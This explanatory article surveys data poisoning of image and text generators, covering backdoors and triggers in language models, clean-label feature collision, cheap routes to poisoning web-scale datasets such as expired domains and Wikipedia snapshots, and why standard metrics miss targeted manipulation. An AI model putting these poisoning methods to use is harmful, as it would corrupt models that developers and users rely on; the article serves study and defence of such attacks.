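# Data poisoning of generative models: broad output degradation versus targeted manipulation

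## How image and text generators learn, and how training data can be poisoned

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A generator, which produces new images or text by imitating the distribution of its training data, can misbehave in very different ways. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacked hundreds of unrelated words in the training captions of Stable Diffusion XL, an image model from 2023, and the model then drew something close to random noise even for prompts that had not been attacked. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the same model, which then produced clean, attractive pictures that matched their prompts but kept showing a brand's logo nobody had asked for.

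The noise is an example of broad degradation, which makes outputs worse across most or all prompts. The logo is an example of targeted manipulation, which changes the model's output in a chosen way while preserving the rest of its behaviour. A company would notice the noise the first time it tried the model, but it might never notice the logo.

### How generators learn to imitate their data

A generator learns from examples, not from a definition of a good picture or a true sentence. Training makes its outputs more like those examples, including any poisoned ones. How training does this depends on the generator's design.

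A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the idea, and GANs dominated image generation until diffusion models overtook them. The generator network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. Both work on the same quantity $V$, in which $x$ is a training image drawn from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$:

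$$V = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images high probabilities and fakes low ones, while the generator network lowers it by producing fakes that the discriminator takes for real. *InfoGAN* (2016) states that, for any fixed $G$, the best possible discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$. Once the fakes follow the same distribution as the data, this equals one half everywhere, and the discriminator can only guess. But $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of whatever images are in the training set. If a share $r$ of them is poison, the target becomes $(1-r)\,p_{\text{clean}} + r\,p_{\text{poison}}$, and a perfectly trained GAN will reproduce the poison at rate $r$.

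Text-to-image diffusion models learn by removing noise. Training takes an image and its caption $y$, and an encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$, a step that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) used to cut the computing bill. The training program then picks a random step $t$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two into $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where later steps contain more noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and an encoded version of the caption, $\tau(y)$, and has to predict the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

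$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting the noise it predicts, using the user's prompt where training used a caption. A decoder then turns the denoised latent into an image, as *What the DAAM* (2022) describes.

The caption influences the image through cross-attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each word in each region of the image. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as a soft alignment between the two. Captions matter for poisoning because training minimises a squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average of all the training images that fit both the noisy mixture and the caption. Early in generation the mixture is nearly pure noise, so the caption largely decides which images go into the average. If an attacker pairs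 enough pictures of cats with captions about dogs, the best prediction for "dog" drifts towards cats. If the same object appears in many pictures whose captions never mention it, the network doesn't learn to associate it with a particular word, and the object can appear under all sorts of prompts.

Language models have a simpler task. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

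$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The loss falls whenever the model assigns more probability to the words in the training text, and false sentences count as much as true ones. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) divides training into two stages. Pre-training runs this prediction task over enormous amounts of uncurated web text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and people's judgements about which of two answers is better (preference data).

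### Kinds of poison and kinds of attacker

Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called a trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes data poisoning as a range from flipped labels, which lower a model's overall performance, to backdoors that leave its accuracy on clean inputs intact. A targeted attack can also work without a trigger. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the logo appeared for users who typed ordinary prompts.

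Poison also varies in how visible it is. Dirty-label poison has a caption that visibly mismatches the content, such as a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog, so a person or an automatic caption checker can spot it. Clean-label poison has a caption or label that looks correct. For example, a picture of a dog may have a caption that mentions a dog, but faint changes to the pixels make a model's image encoder encode it as something closer to a cat.

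Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In a data-only attack, the attacker can add or alter training data but cannot change the training process. In a training-control attack, the attacker also changes the loss, the training procedure or the weights. Several early backdoors in diffusion models needed training control because, as Shan and colleagues point out, their designers modified the denoising steps or the training loss directly. Only someone who trains the model, or who gives a finished model to others, can do that. Anyone who can get a picture or a paragraph into the training set can carry out a data-only attack, so most of the practical concern is about these attacks.

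Researchers report the amount of poison either as a rate (its share of the training data) or as a count (the number of poisoned items). The same amount can seem large as a count and small as a rate. For example, 1,000 poisoned images in a training set of 400 million is a poison rate of 0.00025%.

### Where poison can enter

Scraped web pages give attackers their largest opening to poison training data. Shan and colleagues put the training sets of models like Stable Diffusion at 500 million to 5 billion images, with little moderation beyond an automatic filter that drops images with missing or mismatched captions. Training from scratch is expensive (around $600,000 for the first Stable Diffusion), so developers often update a released model by training it further on newly collected data, and each update gives attackers another chance to add poisoned samples.

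Fine-tuning sets are far smaller and often shared. Users of image models download them from platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai to teach a model a style or improve its quality. A single uploader may control the whole set, which allows poison rates that would be unrealistic on the open web. Poison can also spread through a model's outputs. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on images generated by a poisoned one, the fresh model also learned to reproduce the logo.

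Attackers can also poison post-training data. Developers pay contractors to write example dialogues and rank competing answers, so a dishonest contractor could directly corrupt the data that shapes the finished assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues regard such attacks as more potent than attacks on pre-training data but less practical, since companies often check and curate post-training data by hand. The trillions of tokens of web text used in pre-training are too many to check this way.

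### What it costs to tamper with web-scale data

Much of the older research assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what its old addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or at least 0.10% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset.

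The buyer cannot edit the captions, which are stored in the published list, but this turned out to be weak protection. The researchers trained an image-text model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, and the attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few of the expired domains and monitored the traffic without serving any poisoned data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks, so the 2023 prices make those six look more exposed than they are today.

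Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because training sets use periodic snapshots of the site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot reaches its page stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined that figure with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one open pre-training set and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that set through Wikipedia alone.

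An attacker can add text to some pages they neither own nor can edit by posting public comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a language model's training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled pages. Of the comments the researchers inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of about 0.13%. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the final training set, an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and 1 million pages. Advertisements also place outside text on other people's sites, but they failed completely as a way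 to poison the data because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

The comment estimate is rough because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments, for ethical reasons, and tested only one filtering pipeline. Their count of open comment sections may also be too high, since a saved page does not show any spam protection the live site uses.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains, and found none. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many text datasets, for a different kind of deliberate junk, the output of tools that opponents of AI run on their own websites. They found 564 distinct documents in the crawls from January to June 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service meant to corrupt models. The rest were filler from crawler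 tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page had made it into FineWeb, a released training set.

These numbers are tiny compared with an archive of billions of pages, and the study did not measure any effect on a trained model. But it found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public cleaning pipeline, almost the same as the 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code, even though two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors.

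### How researchers measure the damage

Four measures come up again and again in this literature, and each has a blind spot that a poisoning attack can fall into.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of features, and the measure then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets:

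$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the clean Stable Diffusion XL scored 15.0 and a model that outputs pure noise scored 49.4, so FID clearly shows a general collapse. But it doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a model started drawing cats when users asked for dogs and dogs when they asked for cats, and both requests were equally common, the overall set of pictures and the FID would stay the same.

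The CLIP alignment score measures how well a generated image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in a shared space, with matching pairs close together, and the score is the similarity between the image and the prompt in that space. Scores fall in a narrow range. Shan and colleagues measured 0.33 for the clean model and 0.20 for random noise. The score can detect a cat generated for the prompt "dog", but it is much less sensitive to additions that don't contradict the prompt, such as a logo on a backpack. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with such additions, the score moved from 0.314 to 0.313.

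For text, the usual measure is perplexity. A judge model computes the probability of each token given the preceding ones, and perplexity is the inverse of the (geometric) average:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Zhang, Rando and colleagues classed text as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that the typical token had a predicted probability below 1%. Fluent falsehoods easily stay below that threshold. So do a backdoored model's answers when the trigger is absent, and in this study their perplexity was indistinguishable from that of a clean model's answers.

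Attack success rate is the share of tested outputs that count as a success for the attacker, so it depends on how success is defined. Shan and colleagues used two definitions. Under the first, an attack on "dog" succeeds when a CLIP-based classifier assigns the picture to any category other than dog. Under the second, it succeeds when a human rater finds that the prompt describes the picture poorly. The same simple attack scored 77% under the first definition and 82% under the second. Neither definition requires the picture to show what the attacker wanted, so a ruined image counts as much as one that does, and a high score alone cannot distinguish targeted manipulation from plain damage.

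Clean models also score above zero, up to 8% under the classifier definition. The baseline can be much higher. Graf and colleagues tested whether a language model favored one company over its rival, and their clean models gave the result the attacker wanted in 52 to 55% of comparisons. A poisoned model that scores 73% is about 20 points above that baseline.

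## How poisoning a generator differs from poisoning a classifier

Researchers studied data poisoning in classifiers long before they turned to generators. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". It computes a probability for every category and outputs the most probable one. The decision boundary between two categories is the set of inputs for which they tie. An attack succeeds when an input ends up on the wrong side of this boundary, because the model then outputs the wrong label.

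### How attackers poison a classifier

The simplest attack is label flipping, which changes labels in the training set but not the data themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes experiments from 2011 that used it against support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Some flips were random, and others were chosen to do the most damage.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, tested how much damage an attacker can do by choosing which training labels to flip. Finding the best combination would take far too long, so their algorithm flipped one label at a time, always picking the most harmful one left. With 20% of the labels flipped, a simple linear classifier made 2.8 times as many errors on tumour data, 6.0 times as many on handwritten digits and 4.5 times as many on spam. But the training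 sets had only 100 examples each, and the simulated attacker knew everything about the model and its data.

Neural networks are much more resistant to poisoning. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added mislabelled pictures equal to 3% of a standard photo dataset with ten categories. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fell by only 0.16 percentage points. Their strongest attack, which optimised the poison images for 162 hours, lowered accuracy by 5.54 points.

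Random errors do even less harm, because they don't concentrate on one wrong label. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in 101 labels were then correct, but the network classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. The wrong labels were spread over nine other digits, so the correct label was still the most common one. When the researchers concentrated the errors on particular digits, the network still did well as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any other. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a version of this result. With $K$ categories and evenly spread errors, some networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, if the share of wrong labels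 stays below $(K-1)/K$. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and Rolnick and colleagues' noisiest training set was just under it, at 89%.

Label flipping is dirty-label poison. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used clean-label poison to change how a classifier labels one particular picture, the target $t$. The attacker never alters the target and does not put it in the training set. Instead, the attacker takes an ordinary picture $b$ from another category and searches for a poison image $p$ that looks like $b$ to a person but resembles the target to the network:

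$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's, which is why researchers call the method feature collision. The second term keeps the poison's pixels close to those of $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $b$ is a dog and $t$ is a fish, a human labeller sees a dog and correctly labels the poison "dog". Training the network to put this image on the dog side of the boundary also puts the fish there, because the two have nearly the same features.

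Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a network whose feature layers were frozen, so that training changed only the final layer. They added one poison image to 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, and repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets. The attack worked every time. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 points, from 99.5%, while the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. The set-up helped the attack succeed, since the final layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images and could fit every one of them, including the poison.

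When the researchers retrained the whole network, a single poison image failed because the network learned new features that distinguished the poison from the target. They then used 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of categories. This time, retraining hardly moved the boundary but changed the target's features enough to carry the target across it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the attacker knows the model, but different networks compute different features, so poison made for one may not work on another.

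Backdoors affect every input that contains a trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier that recognised ordinary signs almost as well as a clean one, but labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limits. Their attacker controlled the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can also create a backdoor by poisoning only the data. They added about 50 poisoned images to roughly 600,000 training images for a face-recognition system, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker did not need to know the model or see the rest of the data.

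### A toy example

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 captioned pictures, 100 of which show dogs and are captioned "dog". An attacker adds 25 pictures of cats, also captioned "dog". Poison now makes up 25 of 1,025 pictures, or 2.4% of the data.

Suppose a classifier reads a caption and names the animal in the picture, and its training set pairs "dog" with a dog 100 times and with a cat 25 times. If the classifier follows the majority, it will output "dog" every time, so the attack has no effect. An ordinary image classifier would probably also label both animals correctly, because every photograph of a dog still has the right label, as long as the correctly labelled cats clearly outnumber the 25 mislabelled ones.

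A generator that matches its data will behave differently. When a user asks for a dog, it draws from the distribution of all 125 pictures with that caption, and 20% of its pictures show a cat. In general, if a concept $c$ has $n$ clean pictures with distribution $p$, and an attacker adds $m$ poisoned ones with distribution $q$, the generator learns

$$p_{\text{poisoned}}(x \mid c) = (1-\alpha)\,p(x \mid c) + \alpha\,q(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

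This is the same kind of mixture that a GAN learns from a poisoned training set, except that $\alpha$ is the share of poison within one concept. Adding more cats has very different effects on the two models:

| Cat pictures added | Share of all data | Majority-rule classifier outputs | Generator draws a cat for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4% | dog | 20% of the time |
| 50 | 4.8% | dog | 33% of the time |
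| 100 | 9.1% | tie | 50% of the time |
| 300 | 23.1% | cat | 75% of the time |

The classifier's output doesn't change until the cat examples outnumber the dog examples, and then it is always wrong. The generator has no such threshold, so even one cat example changes its output slightly.

### Why the generator learns a mixture

Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, proved that diffusion models trained on wrong labels do learn this mixture. The proof assumes that mislabelled pictures look like any others from their true category, as the cats in the toy example do. It also explains why the model draws either a dog or a cat, and usually not a blend of the two. At each denoising step, the best prediction is a weighted average of what a pure dog model and a pure cat model would predict. The weight on the cat is

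$$w_{\text{cat}}(z_t) = \frac{\alpha\,q_t(z_t)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_t(z_t)+\alpha\,q_t(z_t)}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of dog and cat pictures after adding the noise of step $t$. This weight is the probability that a noisy picture with the caption "dog" is really a cat. The noise at the start fits dogs and cats equally well, so the weight is close to $\alpha$, or 20%. As a shape emerges, it fits one animal much better than the other, and the weight moves towards 0 or 1. Na and colleagues plotted these weights for a simple model with the same 80/20 split and found this pattern. They also point out that the mixed predictions at high noise lower image quality, so mislabelled data can damage a generator's pictures as well as change their subject.

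The tipping point also shows up in the mathematics of training. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much poison it takes to make training produce a particular set of weights $w$. Training settles where the loss gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel out:

$$(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,g_{\text{poison}} = 0$$

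Here $\lambda$ is the poison's share of the data, and each $g$ is an average gradient, which can be measured along the direction of $w$. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, $g_{\text{poison}}$ can't fall below about −0.28 in that direction, however extreme the poison is. If $g_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.14, any attack that produces the weights $w$ needs poison to make up at least $0.14/(0.14+0.28)$, or a third, of the training set.

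Least-squares regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared error, has no such limit, and any amount of poison, however small, can be enough. Diffusion models also minimise a squared error, but the proof for regression doesn't guarantee that tiny amounts of poison will work on an image generator. The proof covers linear models and allows arbitrarily extreme poison, whereas pixel values have a fixed range.

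### When the toy example breaks down

A language model can behave like either column of the table, depending on how it selects tokens. If it samples from its predicted probabilities, a poisoned continuation with a probability of 20% appears about 20% of the time. If it always selects the most likely token, it behaves more like the classifier, and a less likely continuation may never appear.

But under this rule, poisoned examples don't always have to be the majority to determine the output. Suppose 80% of the training examples continue a sentence truthfully, split equally among five different first words, and the other 20% all continue it with the same false word. Each truthful word has a probability of 16% and the false word has 20%, so the model picks the false word every time.

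Real image generators don't match their data exactly either, and the error can help the attacker. Shan and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept they attacked. They added 500 mislabelled images per attack, which makes $\alpha$ about 18%. The attack succeeded 77% of the time according to the automatic classifier and 82% according to human raters, more than four times the rate the formula predicts. With 1,000 mislabelled images, $\alpha$ was 31% and the success rates were 92% and 98%.

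Part of the gap arises because the researchers also counted ruined pictures and a clean model's occasional failures as successes. The 2,260 images also include some whose captions use a related word, such as "puppy" for "dog", so poison probably made up more than 18% of the captions that contain the attacked word itself. Another cause, Shan and colleagues suggest, is that clean pictures of a concept vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose poison images that all push the model in the same direction. The mixture formula therefore helps explain why small amounts of poison matter, but it predicts exact success rates poorly.

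### Other differences between the two

A generator usually has no single right answer. A classifier's developer can measure its accuracy by testing it on pictures with known labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that abnormal test errors may reveal label flipping, although by then the victim has already trained the model. Some defences also rely on accuracy. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes one that removes training samples if they lower a classifier's accuracy. There is no equivalent measure for a request such as "a dog in a park", which millions of different pictures could satisfy. A picture of a cat would clearly be wrong, but a dog with a branded collar would satisfy the request even if an attacker had caused the brand to appear.

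Many generators also train on free-form captions or plain text instead of discrete labels, so an attacker has no fixed list of categories to flip between. This makes some attacks harder to define, but it also rules out one defence. Paudice and colleagues could repair most of the damage from their label flips by giving each example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. A defender can't take the same kind of vote on captions, because two similar photographs can have completely different captions that are both correct. Shan and colleagues argue that the size and variety of generators' training data, together with the lack of discrete labels, make poison easier to hide.

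Testers have to judge a generator by samples. A classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so one test shows whether an attack on that picture worked. The toy generator, however, draws a correct dog 80% of the time, so a tester who asks for five pictures has a 33% chance of seeing no cats. If $\alpha$ were 1%, the tester would need about 300 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one. Some changes can't be seen in any single picture because they affect only how often features appear or which ones appear together.

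A generator's outputs can also become training data for other models, as they did in the logo experiment. Classifiers can pass on errors too, when developers use them to label new data, but a generator supplies the pictures or text themselves. Mohus and colleagues warn that an attacker's changes could carry over into models trained on synthetic datasets, which organisations use in place of sensitive data in fields such as medical imaging. If half the dog pictures in a new training set came from the toy generator, and nobody filtered them, 10% of that set's "dog" pictures would show cats without the attacker having to touch the set.

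### Why poison rates can mislead

Shan and colleagues report that, in earlier research on classifiers, a backdoor needed a poison rate above 5%, and an indiscriminate attack, which lowers overall accuracy, needed more than 20%. In a dataset of 600 million images, that would be more than 30 million poisoned images for a backdoor and more than 120 million for an indiscriminate attack. This helps explain why many people thought large image generators were safe from poisoning.

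Even for classifiers, these figures are not firm minimums. Chen and colleagues needed to poison only about 0.008% of the training data for their backdoor, and Shafahi and colleagues used a single poison image, 0.06% of their training set of dogs and fish. The 20% figure fits better with the weak results of indiscriminate attacks on neural networks, but the damage at a given rate varies. In 2022, Lu and colleagues held the rate at 3% and found that two older attacks became less effective as the training set grew.

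A more basic problem with a rate over the whole dataset is that, for a generator that follows prompts, most of the data has little to do with the concept under attack. Suppose the toy dataset grows to a million pictures but still has only 100 clean dogs. The 25 cats are now 0.0025% of the data, but a generator that matches its data still draws a cat for 20% of "dog" prompts. Another 100 clean dogs would cut this to 11%, while a million more pictures of buildings would not change it. Most words appear in only a tiny share of real captions, so an attacker who targets one word competes with far less clean data than the size of the dataset suggests.

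Backdoors are an extreme case. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, then $n = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, however large the dataset is. A model still has to see enough poisoned examples to learn the association, so one may not be enough. But the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their rate. Mohus and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 250 documents can be enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

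The overall poison rate is more useful for a generator that takes no prompt, such as one that only draws faces. Its whole training set is effectively one concept, so the overall rate equals $\alpha$.

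## Why early attacks on generators mostly lowered overall quality

Many early experiments on poisoning generators used GANs that took no written prompt, so an attacker could not tie a change to a particular word. The attacks usually tried only to make the pictures worse. One method, taken from research on classifiers, alters a few pixels in each training picture.

### How altered pixels spoil training

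Chaudhury and Yamasaki (2020), in *Investigating Generalization in Neural Networks under Optimally Evolved Training Perturbations*, made the same tiny alteration to every training picture in a category, and a different one for each category. The labels stayed correct, so this was clean-label poison. If every picture of a 3 has the same altered pixel, a network can get the label right from that pixel alone, without learning what a 3 looks like. A network that relies on this shortcut fails on ordinary pictures because they don't have the altered pixel.

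A search program looked for the most harmful alterations. It trained a network on each candidate version of the data and tried to maximise the gap

$$R_{\text{clean}}(h^*) - R_{\text{poisoned}}(h^*)$$

where $R$ is the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong, and $h^*$ is the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the poisoned data. The program also favoured alterations that a second network could easily detect. The more the poisoned pictures differ from clean ones, the weaker the theoretical guarantee that a classifier trained on one set will work on the other.

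After normal training on photographs of house numbers, the ResNet-20 network classified 93.5% of clean test pictures correctly. Altering one pixel in each training picture reduced its accuracy to 31.3%. Altering two reduced it to 14.9%, and altering five reduced it to 9.3%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Using a search to place the pixel made little difference. With one randomly placed pixel, ResNet-20's accuracy was 30.3%. On two other networks, the search lowered accuracy by about 4 points more than random placement, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

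In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network, and the maps highlighted the background. Networks trained with Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight, did very badly, but those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent held up much better. The method would be impractical as an attack on web data because the researchers altered every picture in the training set.

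Chaudhury, Roy and colleagues extended the attack to GANs in *Adversarial Training Time Attack Against Discriminative and Generative Convolutional Models* (2021). They targeted the discriminator, and the GAN then produced poor pictures. Mohus and colleagues explain that the model learns unimportant pixel information instead of meaningful features.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a perfectly trained GAN would reproduce the altered pixels and draw everything else normally. The damage probably arises during training. If every real picture has an altered pixel and the early fakes don't, the discriminator can recognise a fake from that pixel alone, so its feedback gives the generator very little information about shapes or textures. For classifiers, Chaudhury and colleagues proposed a remedy that fits this account. Their loss also rewards the network for retaining information about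 the whole picture.

GANs are harder to damage when the attacker controls only part of the data. *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (Rudavskyy and Miri, 2022) tested four GAN designs on pictures of digits and clothes, poisoning 10% or 20% of the data. Half of the experiments used crude pictures from a barely trained GAN, altered so that a discriminator would rate them as real. The other half used genuine training pictures, altered so that a discriminator would rate them as fake.

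An attack counted as successful only if it raised FID clearly above that of a clean GAN and above that of a GAN trained on crude pictures without the alterations. Rudavskyy and Miri ran each combination 50 times, and 13 of the 32 combinations succeeded. Eight of those were against a single design, WGAN-GP, which was vulnerable in every combination. They concluded that such attacks are difficult in practice. They also found that a statistically significant rise in FID could be too small to see in the pictures.

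### Perturbations that protect artists' pictures

Some artists damage training data to protect their own work. They add a protective perturbation, a faint change to a picture's pixels meant to make fine-tuning on that picture fail. Glaze, a 2023 tool that protects artists' styles, works this way, as does Mist, from the same year.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, divide these perturbations into two main types. Encoder attacks, including Glaze, make the model's encoder confuse the artist's picture $x$ with an unrelated picture $x_g$. They search for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

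$$\min_\delta \; \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|\le\kappa$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\kappa$ keeps the change small. This is close to the feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used against classifiers. Diffuser attacks instead make the picture as hard as possible to denoise:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right] \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|\le\kappa$$

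Here $z'_t$ is the perturbed picture's latent with the noise of step $t$ added. The formula is the ordinary training loss, which training lowers by changing the model. The attacker instead changes the picture to raise it. Mist combines both types.

Styborski and colleagues studied how such poisons affect textual inversion, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds one new "word" and leaves the image model itself unchanged. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and trained on ten objects that were new to it, with five pictures of each.

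The poisons acted mainly at low and middle noise levels, roughly steps 0 to 600 out of 1,000. At step 0 the picture contains no noise, so the model has no information about the noise it must predict. Its best prediction is zero whatever the caption, and training barely changes what the new word represents. At the last step the input is pure noise, which the model only has to copy, so its error is close to zero and there is again little to learn. Most learning therefore happens between these extremes. A diffuser attack averages over the same steps, so its perturbation also has most of its effect there. In a comparison of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pictures, the poison raised the prediction error at low and middle noise levels but left it unchanged at step 0 and at high noise levels.

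The poisons also made the new word represent the background of a picture as much as the object. Training on clean pictures mainly reduced the error on the object, but training on poisoned pictures reduced the errors on the object and the background by the same proportion. The perturbation covers the whole picture because the limit $\kappa$ usually applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can alter every pixel without having to change any of them less.

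These findings suggested a defence with three parts. It compresses each picture as a JPEG, which removes much of the fine perturbation, then trains only at higher noise levels and counts only errors on the object itself. The researchers tested it against six poisons on a larger set of 101 concepts. They scored how closely the generated pictures resembled clean versions of the training pictures, using an image-recognition model called DINOv2:

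| Training method | Clean pictures | Average over six poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary textual inversion | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| High noise levels only | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Errors on the object only | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.46 |

With all three parts of the defence, poisoned pictures were as useful for training as clean ones were without it. But the explanation based on noise levels fits some poisons better than others. Training only at high noise levels more than doubled the score against two poisons, from 0.10 to 0.25 and 0.23. It barely helped against a third and made the results worse against the other three.

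None of the six poisons was Glaze or Mist, but one was an encoder attack like Glaze, and the full defence raised the score against it from 0.10 to 0.46. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang et al.) cites other research in which simple processing, such as upscaling, weakened protections of this kind. Artists are at a disadvantage because they must choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, while anyone who trains on it can choose a defence later.

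Like the attacks on GANs, protective perturbations don't aim for a particular output, because an artist who wants to prevent imitation has no reason to care what the failed imitations look like. They don't cause broad degradation in the strict sense, though. Textual inversion adds only one word to the model, so a failure affects only prompts that use that word.

### Why damage is easier than control

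Mohus and colleagues give one reason why early attacks offered little control. In their account, the attacks that changed particular features had to alter the loss or pair inputs with chosen outputs. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset has much less influence over which features the model associates.

The experiments suggest other reasons why degradation came first, although the researchers don't offer them as explanations. One is that there are far more ways to ruin a picture than to add a particular logo to it. Rudavskyy and Miri expected their attack to produce either worse pictures or more bad ones, and either would have counted as success. Similarly, an encoder attack can imitate almost any unrelated picture.

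An undirected attack may also need less knowledge of the model. Chaudhury and Yamasaki's random pixels did about as much damage as their optimised ones, so the attacker didn't need to optimise them. This is only partly true of other attacks. Rudavskyy and Miri assumed that the attacker knew the GAN's architecture and training settings, and diffuser attacks use a real diffusion model to calculate their perturbations. Even so, these attackers don't need to know which of the model's internal features represent a smile or a hat.

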